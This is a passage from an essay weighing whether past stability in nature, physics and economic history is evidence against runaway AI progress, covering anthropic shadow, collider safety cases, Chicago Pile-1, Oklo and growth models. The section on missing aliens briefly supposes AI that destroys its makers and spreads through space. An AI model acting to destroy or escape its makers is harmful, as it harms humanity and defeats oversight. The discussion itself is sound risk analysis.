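Some past events are missing from the record because nobody could have survived to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of extreme catastrophes. Its main example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago.

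Ćirković and colleagues suppose that such an eruption has a 0.5 chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on all of them. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

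Suppose an eruption has probability P, and people survive it with probability Q. Given that people exist, the probability that an eruption happened in the past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The true probability, P, is larger by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because nobody is left to find evidence of an eruption that kills everyone. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to cause extinction, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the region of unobservable events the anthropic shadow.

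They suggest that the record of impact craters might show the effect, since large craters are mostly old. A recent impact by an asteroid 100 kilometres across would have left nobody to find the crater. The effect should be weaker where evidence comes from elsewhere, as with exploding stars seen in other galaxies.

If this argument is right, Newman's remark that the Earth is still here proves much less than it seems to.

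In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Thomas argues that this is a mistake. Thomas agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. But their survival is also evidence, because people are much more likely to survive many periods in a row if eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this cancels the bias.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose people have lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and they had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

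If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, the chance of surviving all eleven periods is 0.14%. If it is 1/11, the chance of surviving is 39%. Survival alone therefore favours 1/11 by about 280 to one. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Taken together, these two results still favour 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 70 to one (280 divided by 4).

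Thomas argues that survivors can use their survival as evidence, even though they could never have observed anything else. In Thomas's thought experiment, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill knows everything that Jack knows about Earth's history. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. The only relevant difference between them is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, which gives neither of them evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same conclusion.

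Thomas uses two cases to show that a selection effect depends on how the sample came about, as well as on what it could have contained. The usual comparisons with survivorship bias leave out how the sample came about. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people over 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher picked them for having survived. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet.

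The argument is open to dispute because a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live, and philosophers disagree about how to reason when an event affects the number of observers. Thomas assumes that someone who knows the chance of an eruption should be exactly that confident in an eruption, as with a coin toss, and acknowledges that this will be controversial. But the alternative has strange consequences too. Thomas quotes an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who write that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival cannot rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 1,000 years. The Earth would then have survived for 4.6 million times the average interval between sterilisations. It is hard to believe that surviving so long is no evidence against such frequent sterilisation.

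### Runaways that people would have survived

This dispute hardly matters for most of the loops that skeptics mention. If Intel had run away, it might have taken over the chip industry or even the economy, but people would still have been around to write about it. In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, a survival chance of Q = 1 gives a correction factor of 1, so there is no bias to correct. Even if a runaway had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the factor would be only about 1.06 when P is 0.5.

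People who ask why no runaway has occurred can still count its absence as evidence, even though an economic explosion in 1850, for example, might have changed the world so much that nobody would now be asking. They are in the same position as Jack. An outsider who watched the Earth for two centuries and saw no explosion would also learn something from it.

So the survivorship effect does little to help people who worry about runaway AI when the comparison is with companies, sciences or economies. It helps them more to argue that those loops were open or had a lower gain. The effect is more relevant to processes that could have sterilised the planet, but even there Thomas's reply is strong. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history is generally a poor source of statistics about dangers that humans create, including AI. AI laboratories have had only a few decades in which to automate themselves,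 compared with the billions of years in which asteroids could have hit the Earth.

### The missing aliens

Other civilisations might have automated their research long ago. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. A civilisation that spread at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If AI research tends to run away and the resulting AI tends to spread through space, some of it might be visible by now, but astronomers have found no sign of it.

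This silence concerns the right kind of feedback loop, which human history does not, but nobody knows how many civilisations have had the chance to start one. Suppose ten civilisations in the galaxy had automated their research, and runaway AI would have given each a 50% chance of producing a visible expansion. The chance of silence would then be about 0.1%, and a 30% belief in runaway AI would fall to about 0.04%. But if civilisations are so rare that there was only a 5% chance of any visible expansion, the belief would fall only to 29%.

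Someone who thinks civilisations are as likely to be rare as common should give silence a probability of about 48% if AI runs away. Observing silence then lowers a 30% belief in runaway AI to about 17%, and raises the probability that civilisations are rare from 50% to about 58%. Silence is only partial evidence against runaway AI, because it is also evidence that there is no one to build the AI, that such an AI would not spread, or that astronomers would not recognise it if it did.

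The lack of any sign of aliens is also evidence against disasters in which civilisations build AI and are destroyed by it. Some people see it as a sign that such disasters happen, since they would explain why there are no alien visitors. But an AI able to destroy its makers might well be able to spread without them, so the absence of alien machines would still need explaining.

Survivorship matters here because an expanding civilisation might take over planets before anyone could evolve on them. By Thomas's reasoning, the Earth's long history without a takeover is still evidence that takeovers are rare in this part of the universe. Separately, the speed of expansion affects how much warning we would get. If a civilisation a billion light years away set out towards the Earth at half the speed of light, its light would arrive a billion years before it did. At 99% of the speed of light, the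 warning would last only about ten million years. An empty sky is therefore much better evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion, which would probably not be visible yet.

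## Colliders and nuclear piles as test cases

When physicists build a more powerful particle collider, some people worry that it could destroy the Earth. Part of the usual answer is that nature has been producing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. This resembles the skeptics' argument about AI. It is a good answer for colliders, but the same reasoning would have failed for uranium, which lay in the ground for more than a billion years without a self-sustaining chain reaction before physicists started one in 1942.

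### Collisions that have already happened

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US, smashed gold nuclei together. Shortly before it started up, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) considered three. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light. Or it might produce a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack.

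A dangerous strangelet would grow through a feedback loop. Its negative charge would attract a nucleus, and absorbing the nucleus would make its charge positive. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and it could attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues expected such an object to grow exponentially and knew of no absolute barrier to its growth. But they had strong theoretical reasons to think that it could not exist and that a hot collision would be a very poor way to make one.

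Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, offer a check that depends less on theory. Hut and Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None had changed the state of empty space. RHIC's operators planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the record puts the chance that any of them would cause such a change at no more than about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, the same figure that Laplace's rule gives. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and counting only gold nuclei weakens the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

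The cosmic-ray record is harder to use for strangelets. The Earth is a poor test because cosmic rays mostly hit the light nuclei in its atmosphere. The Moon is a better test because it has no atmosphere and its rocks contain plenty of iron. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times.

But RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet could have come out almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and whatever they produce keeps moving. A fast strangelet would probably break apart against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a strangelet made on the Moon was only a millionth as likely to survive as one made at RHIC.

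| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for breakup | Upper limit on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy nuclei like gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

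The lunar collisions that most closely match RHIC's number only as many as RHIC itself would produce, so the Moon's survival is almost no evidence that RHIC is safe. This is the reference-class problem again. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron nearly as good as gold for making them. These judgments are reasonable, but they are based on physics rather than on the Moon's survival.

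Dar, De Rújula and Heinz looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of these collisions would leave a slow strangelet, which would eventually drift into a newly forming star and destroy it. The explosion would look like a supernova, and supernovae are rare enough to limit the risk to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's lifetime. This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing.

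In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined such gaps and noted that they leave the theoretical arguments intact. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They relied mainly on theory, and pointed out that a gap in the cosmic-ray record doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

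### A better test in dense stars

The speed objection came up again with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly, but *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined what would happen if they didn't.

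Cosmic rays hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), compared with at most 14 TeV at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but the products of cosmic-ray collisions also move much faster. An electrically charged black hole produced this way would still slow down as it passed through matter. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop heavier ones. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and could pass straight through both. The LHC might make a few neutral black holes slow enough for the Earth to capture, so the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not enough to rule out this danger.

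Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of ordinary stars. These are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from inside. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

How quickly a black hole would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside the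 stars, which makes their conclusion safer.

The survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars is much better evidence of the LHC's safety than the survival of the Earth, because these stars faced collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's and would have trapped the products more reliably. But the result holds only for the conditions that Giddings and Mangano checked. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) rechecked the white dwarfs and neutron stars in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*.

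### Lucky survivors and mistaken arguments

Survivorship could still distort the record, since nobody would be left to observe that a strangelet had destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth's survival. Mars's survival is one example, because people on Earth could have noticed if it had turned into a black hole. The survival of many stars for more than ten billion years is even better evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

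A change in the state of empty space is harder to rule out, because it would travel at the speed of light and kill observers the moment they could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated this risk from the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were common, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They read the Brookhaven report as showing that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to set one off, which would put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

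*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's formation date is irrelevant if disasters only destroy planets that already exist, because planets that formed early and late would have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve. This is correct, but a change in empty space would also ruin regions where planets had not yet formed, so the date is still relevant to that kind of disaster. If Thomas is right that survivors can count their own survival as evidence, the case for safety is even stronger.

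Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit on collider risk holds only if nature produces equivalent events more often than people do. They say that their limit does not cover nuclear war or engineered microorganisms, which require technology that does not occur in nature.

Even a sound record is only as reliable as the argument that applies it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

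P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, or 1,000 times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

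*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Ord and colleagues note that the supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one step is wrong. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument for survivorship.

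A safety case is stronger when it rests on independent arguments, because it is wrong only if all of them fail. Giddings and Mangano give three: black holes made in a collider should evaporate, any that didn't should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or Sun, and any neutral ones should have destroyed dense stars that still exist. The first two rely on related quantum physics, so they could fail together, but the third relies mostly on gravity and the observed ages of stars.

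### How uranium became a chain reaction

Uranium's past stability was a poor guide to what happened in December 1942, when Chicago Pile-1 produced the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In 1940, someone could have argued that uranium was safe because no lump of it was known to have started a chain reaction. The record behind this claim would have been enormous, since billions of tonnes of uranium had been in the Earth's crust for a very long time.

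When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases 2.4 neutrons on average. Some split other nuclei, some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, and some escape. The gain of the chain reaction is the neutron multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. In ordinary ore, k is below 1 because only about 0.7% of the uranium is uranium-235 and too many neutrons are absorbed or escape without splitting a nucleus. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously all the time, but the chains they start soon die out.

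The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues found ways to waste fewer neutrons. They placed lumps of uranium among blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium-235. An early pile at Columbia University, in 1941, had a k of 0.87, and a second, without the iron cans that had held the uranium, reached 0.918. These figures were for a pile of infinite size, from which no neutrons escape, so no pile of either design, however large, could have sustained a chain reaction.

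The team next improved the purity of its materials, since traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes obtaining pure enough graphite and uranium as probably the greatest difficulty in the project. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* reports that the better materials gave values of k between 1.03 and 1.07 for a pile of infinite size. After that, the team only had to build a pile large enough that few neutrons escaped through its surface.

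They built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court at the University of Chicago, adding layers about 10 centimetres thick and measuring the neutrons as they went. Fermi gives these readings from a detector near the centre:

| Layers | Neutron reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared, divided by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
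| 57 | rises without limit | – |

The reading levelled off after every layer up to the 54th, so anyone checking only for a runaway would have found none. But the last column was falling towards zero, the point at which the reaction would sustain itself, and the team could work out in advance that it would get there at about the 56th layer. They stopped at the 57th, with cadmium strips in place to absorb neutrons and hold the reaction back.

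On 2 December 1942, the Nuclear Museum recounts, Fermi had a colleague pull the last cadmium rod out another 12 inches, and the pile became self-sustaining. With all the cadmium removed, k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, was about 1.0006, so 10,000 fissions led to 10,006 in the next round. At a k of 0.9994, each stray neutron would have started a chain of about 1,700 neutrons before the chain died out. A difference in k of about a tenth of one per cent separated a pile whose activity always levelled off from one whose activity kept growing.

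In the first run, the neutron intensity still doubled only about once a minute, and the safety rods stopped the reaction at half a watt. At a gain of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds, so the average round lasted about a twentieth of a second. Most neutrons appear immediately after a fission, but a small share emerge much later, and these slowed the reaction enough for people to control it.

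The pile also came up in a debate about AI between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano had argued that a slightly less capable AI would come before an extremely capable one and would already have large effects. Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile also existed "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. He is right that a nearly critical pile can have almost none of the effects of a critical one. But the team had watched k approach 1 for weeks, and the critical pile produced only half a watt at first. The example is therefore better evidence for a sharp threshold than for a surprise or a sudden explosion.

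### A reactor in the ground

The claim that uranium ore had never started a chain reaction was also false. In 1972, French researchers found that some uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained less uranium-235 than it should have. The missing uranium-235 had split in a natural reactor between 1.7 and 1.8 billion years ago. The reactor ran on and off for a few hundred thousand years, with groundwater slowing the neutrons as the graphite did in Chicago.

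Ore could do this then because uranium-235 made up a higher share of its uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, compared with about 4.5 billion for the more common uranium-238, so its share has fallen from about 3% at the time of Oklo to 0.7% today. Natural reactors of this kind are no longer possible because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction in uranium with so little uranium-235.

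So the long quiet record began after a change in the ore had lowered k. Fermi's team raised k again with graphite and purer materials. Oklo also shows how incomplete a record can be, since a reactor ran there for hundreds of thousands of years and nobody knew until 30 years after people had built their own.

### When the old conditions cover the new ones

Past stability is good evidence about a new case when the old conditions gave a runaway at least as good a chance as the new ones do. The survival of dense stars is therefore good evidence that any black holes the LHC might make would be harmless, because the stars faced collisions at least as violent and would have trapped any black holes that formed. The stability of uranium ore was not good evidence about Chicago Pile-1, because the ore was never as pure as the pile's uranium or surrounded by graphite. Observing more ore, or watching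 it for another billion years, would not have made the evidence better.

The comparison has to include everything that affects the gain, and identifying those factors takes some theory. RHIC's collisions had more total energy than those of any earlier accelerator, but Jaffe and colleagues point out that a batter hitting a fastball involves far more energy. The energy's concentration in a tiny space matters, rather than the total. Comparing concentrations was still not enough to settle the question, because the speed of the collision products also turned out to matter.

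In the history of science, people did the thinking. A skeptic who uses that history as evidence against runaway AI progress would have to show either that replacing people with AI has little effect on the feedback loop's gain, or that some past loop was at least as favourable to a runaway in other ways.

If the old conditions don't cover the new ones, past stability no longer counts as evidence against a runaway, but that alone doesn't make a runaway likely. The Columbia piles were already very different from anything in the ground, yet when Fermi's team measured k, the neutron multiplication factor, they found that the piles fell well short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

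## Whether a growth loop already ran in economic history

Some economists think the human population was in a runaway from prehistory until the 1960s. In their account, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If they are right, the population's growth rate kept rising on its own for thousands of years, and hardly anyone living through it could have noticed. That would contradict the skeptics' second premise, that people know of no past runaway, which Newman, Naam and Chollet all treat as fairly obvious.

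### Why the loop speeds up

The loop needs only two assumptions, which *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines in a simple model. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that before modern times better technology led to more people rather than richer people. If a new plough improved the harvest, the population grew until the average person was living near subsistence again.

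The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Inventions can spread to everyone, because one farmer's use of crop rotation doesn't stop another farmer from using it. Doubling the population therefore doubles the rate at which technology improves.

Let P be the population. By the second assumption, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P. By the first, the growth rate of the population is proportional to that of technology. So

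growth rate of P = cP,

where c is a constant. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times P, or cP². The growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so growth is faster than exponential.

Suppose c is 0.5% a year for every billion people. A population of one billion then takes 100 years to reach two billion, 50 more to reach four billion and 25 more to reach eight billion. In general, 1/P falls by c every year, so P = 1/(1/P₀ − ct) after t years, where P₀ is the starting population. The population becomes infinite after 1/(cP₀) years, or 200 years in this example.

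### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC, when *Homo erectus* was already making tools, to 1990. Some of the estimates are below, each with the growth rate over the period that followed.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 |
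| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,400 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |

Across the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. This straight-line relationship accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gives more weight to the longer periods.

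A growth rate can rise over time for many reasons, so Kremer also compared regions. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea over several land bridges and left parts of the world with almost no contact with one another. If ideas come from people, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced fastest.

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas, with less than half as much land, had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania had neither, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, only about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference to technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking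 in order of land area would be only 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

This comparison is better evidence for the loop than the rising growth rate is, but it includes only five cases, and they differ in more than size. For example, the Old World had more plants and animals worth domesticating, and more than half of Australia is desert. The model's predictions are also rough. When Kremer set c to match the Old World, the model predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500. That is about a sixth of the figure Kremer used for comparison, which is at the low end of a wide range of estimates.

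### An infinite population by November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had found the same pattern a generation earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

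population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99.

The best fit put doomsday, when the population would become infinite, in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They picked Friday 13 November, presumably as a joke. But the curve was typically within 7% of the population estimates, and they calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years.

That Friday has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The figures below compare the curve with Kremer's data for the decades before and after the curve was published.

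| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve | Actual population at the end (billions) | Population on the curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.8% | 1.4% | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.69 | 3.28 |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.45 | 3.97 |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.33 | 5.03 |

For a while after 1960, the population grew even faster than the curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The population was so far ahead by then that it stayed above the curve for decades, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) points out that it was still above it in 1994. Anyone who checked only the population's size would have thought the prediction was on track for about 20 years after the growth rate had stopped following it.

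### How the loop opened

Von Foerster and colleagues thought people would always find ways to feed themselves, but expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" unless society limited families to just over two children. Birth rates did fall, but Kremer attributes this to rising incomes.

In the simplest version of the model, the population instantly reaches whatever size the land can feed. Real populations take time to grow, and even the fastest add only a few per cent a year. As technology improved faster and faster, population growth could no longer keep up, and the average person became richer.

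At low incomes, extra income means more children are born and survive. At higher incomes, people tend to have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean parents give up more pay for time spent raising them, and partly because people spend longer in education. This change, called the demographic transition, broke the link from more output to more people, and so to more inventors.

People still had ideas, and ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people, so the loop was open. In the growth models that Kremer borrows for the modern period, technology advances at a steady rate as long as the population also grows at a steady rate. Steady growth in rich countries since the demographic transition is therefore what we would expect from an open loop, and it is little evidence of how a closed loop would behave.

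The loop did not break completely, because a rich society can still turn output into research by training more of its people as scientists. But this has a limit, since the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%.

AI could restore the missing link between better technology and more research labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reviews some models in which doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the research labour that the same computers supply, without more people having to be born or educated.

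This history also gives skeptics some support. The population loop stopped because its success had a side effect that von Foerster's curve left out. Recursive self-improvement might have a similar side effect that nobody has thought of.

### Doubts about the ancient numbers

All this assumes that growth accelerated for thousands of years. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did. Most of Kremer's figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical but said they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky." Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

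Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates would make the pattern harder to find. If an estimate is too low, for example, growth afterwards looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. But the errors in guesses can also be systematic. McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted a smooth exponential curve, so that figure is a poor test of whether growth was exponential. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that "econometric analysis of guesses is not going to lead to the truth".

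An error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent acceleration. In Kremer's figures, growth rose from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061% between then and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, 50% higher than the estimate, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. Even with the original figures, Garfinkel found no clear acceleration before 1700. He let the growth rate vary with population raised to some power, where 0 means exponential growth and 1 means Kremer's model. The data were consistent with powers from about −0.2 to 0.5.

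Population growth has certainly accelerated to some extent. At 0.04% a year, two people would have become four million in about 36,000 years. Humans existed for much longer than that before farming, so their average growth rate in that period must have been far lower. The data are better after 1500. Between 1500 and 1960, the population increased about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold, which is close to what Kremer's model predicts.

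Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-running loop. In one account he discusses, growing trade raised English wages. High wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and growing research then helped growth sustain itself. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that explanations with many separate causes don't show why they would all change at once. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with a loop that runs through people and ideas.

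If Garfinkel is right, the skeptics' premise survives for most of history, because growth rates did not keep rising for thousands of years. But it must also hold for the Industrial Revolution, and the economist Brad DeLong argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the singularity already happened, in the long nineteenth century. A skeptic can answer that growth soon stabilized again, but someone in 1700 who used thousands of years of slow growth to predict the next two centuries would have been badly wrong.

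### A few separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson also rejects a single accelerating curve, but draws a more dramatic conclusion than Garfinkel. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the history of world output into three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Hanson estimates that it doubles every 6.3 years under industry, once the transition from farming is complete.

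In this account, fast-growing activities often appear inside a slower economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Such activities almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them, much as Vinding expects AI to do. Very rarely, one of them transforms the whole economy, which then grows at the new rate.

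Hanson's three-era model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a curve like von Foerster's. The smaller error is partly to be expected, because Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, which usually improves the fit. The model has also predicted later growth poorly. It implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years in the early 21st century, but by Roodman's figures the last doubling before 2019 took 19 years.

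If another jump as large as the earlier ones came, output would double every week or two. Hanson thought such a jump might happen within a century, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he suggests that machines with human-level intelligence could cause it. The forecast of a week or two is based on only two jumps in economic history and a comparison with the growth of animal brains, so it deserves little confidence.

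On Hanson's reading, the skeptics' premise that past growth was stable is nearly true, but it is much less useful as evidence against runaway AI progress. The growth rate stayed constant within each era, so growth was not running away. But farming societies had grown steadily for thousands of years before the rate rose more than a hundredfold, and the length of that record gave no sign of the change.

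### An explosion date of 2047

Roodman, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the idea of a single curve but allowed for wars, plagues and other shocks. He fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, output can become infinite by 3000 BC or still be finite in AD 5000, depending on the random shocks. In those that start in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

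In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This is a weaker effect than in Kremer's model, where the power is 1. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that any power above zero still makes output reach infinity in finite time, so disproving Kremer's value doesn't disprove the loop. Garfinkel agreed that the important question is whether the power is above zero.

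Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history suggested. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On Roodman's fitted curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. To reach that level from the actual 2019 figure of $74 trillion, output would have to grow about 11% a year, roughly three times the average rate since 2000.

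The demographic transition would explain much of this shortfall. Most of the data behind Roodman's model come from centuries in which extra output produced extra people, and the model projects that relationship into a period when it no longer holds. He leaves open whether the slowdown is permanent.

Roodman takes his model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could go up or down, not as a forecast. In one of his simulations, rapid growth uses up natural resources and output collapses. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause if growth accelerates again.

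On Roodman's reading, the stability that skeptics cite describes only recent decades rather than most of the last 12,000 years. In those decades, richer societies also stopped producing more people, so the period is weak evidence about a loop in which output can buy more researchers directly.

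## What steady growth reveals about the strength of the research loop

Recent economic growth is much more informative when considered alongside the number of researchers who produced it. The US economy has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The number of researchers has grown much faster. According to Jones (2002), about 0.25% of American workers did research and development in 1950, and by 1993 that share had tripled while the workforce also grew.

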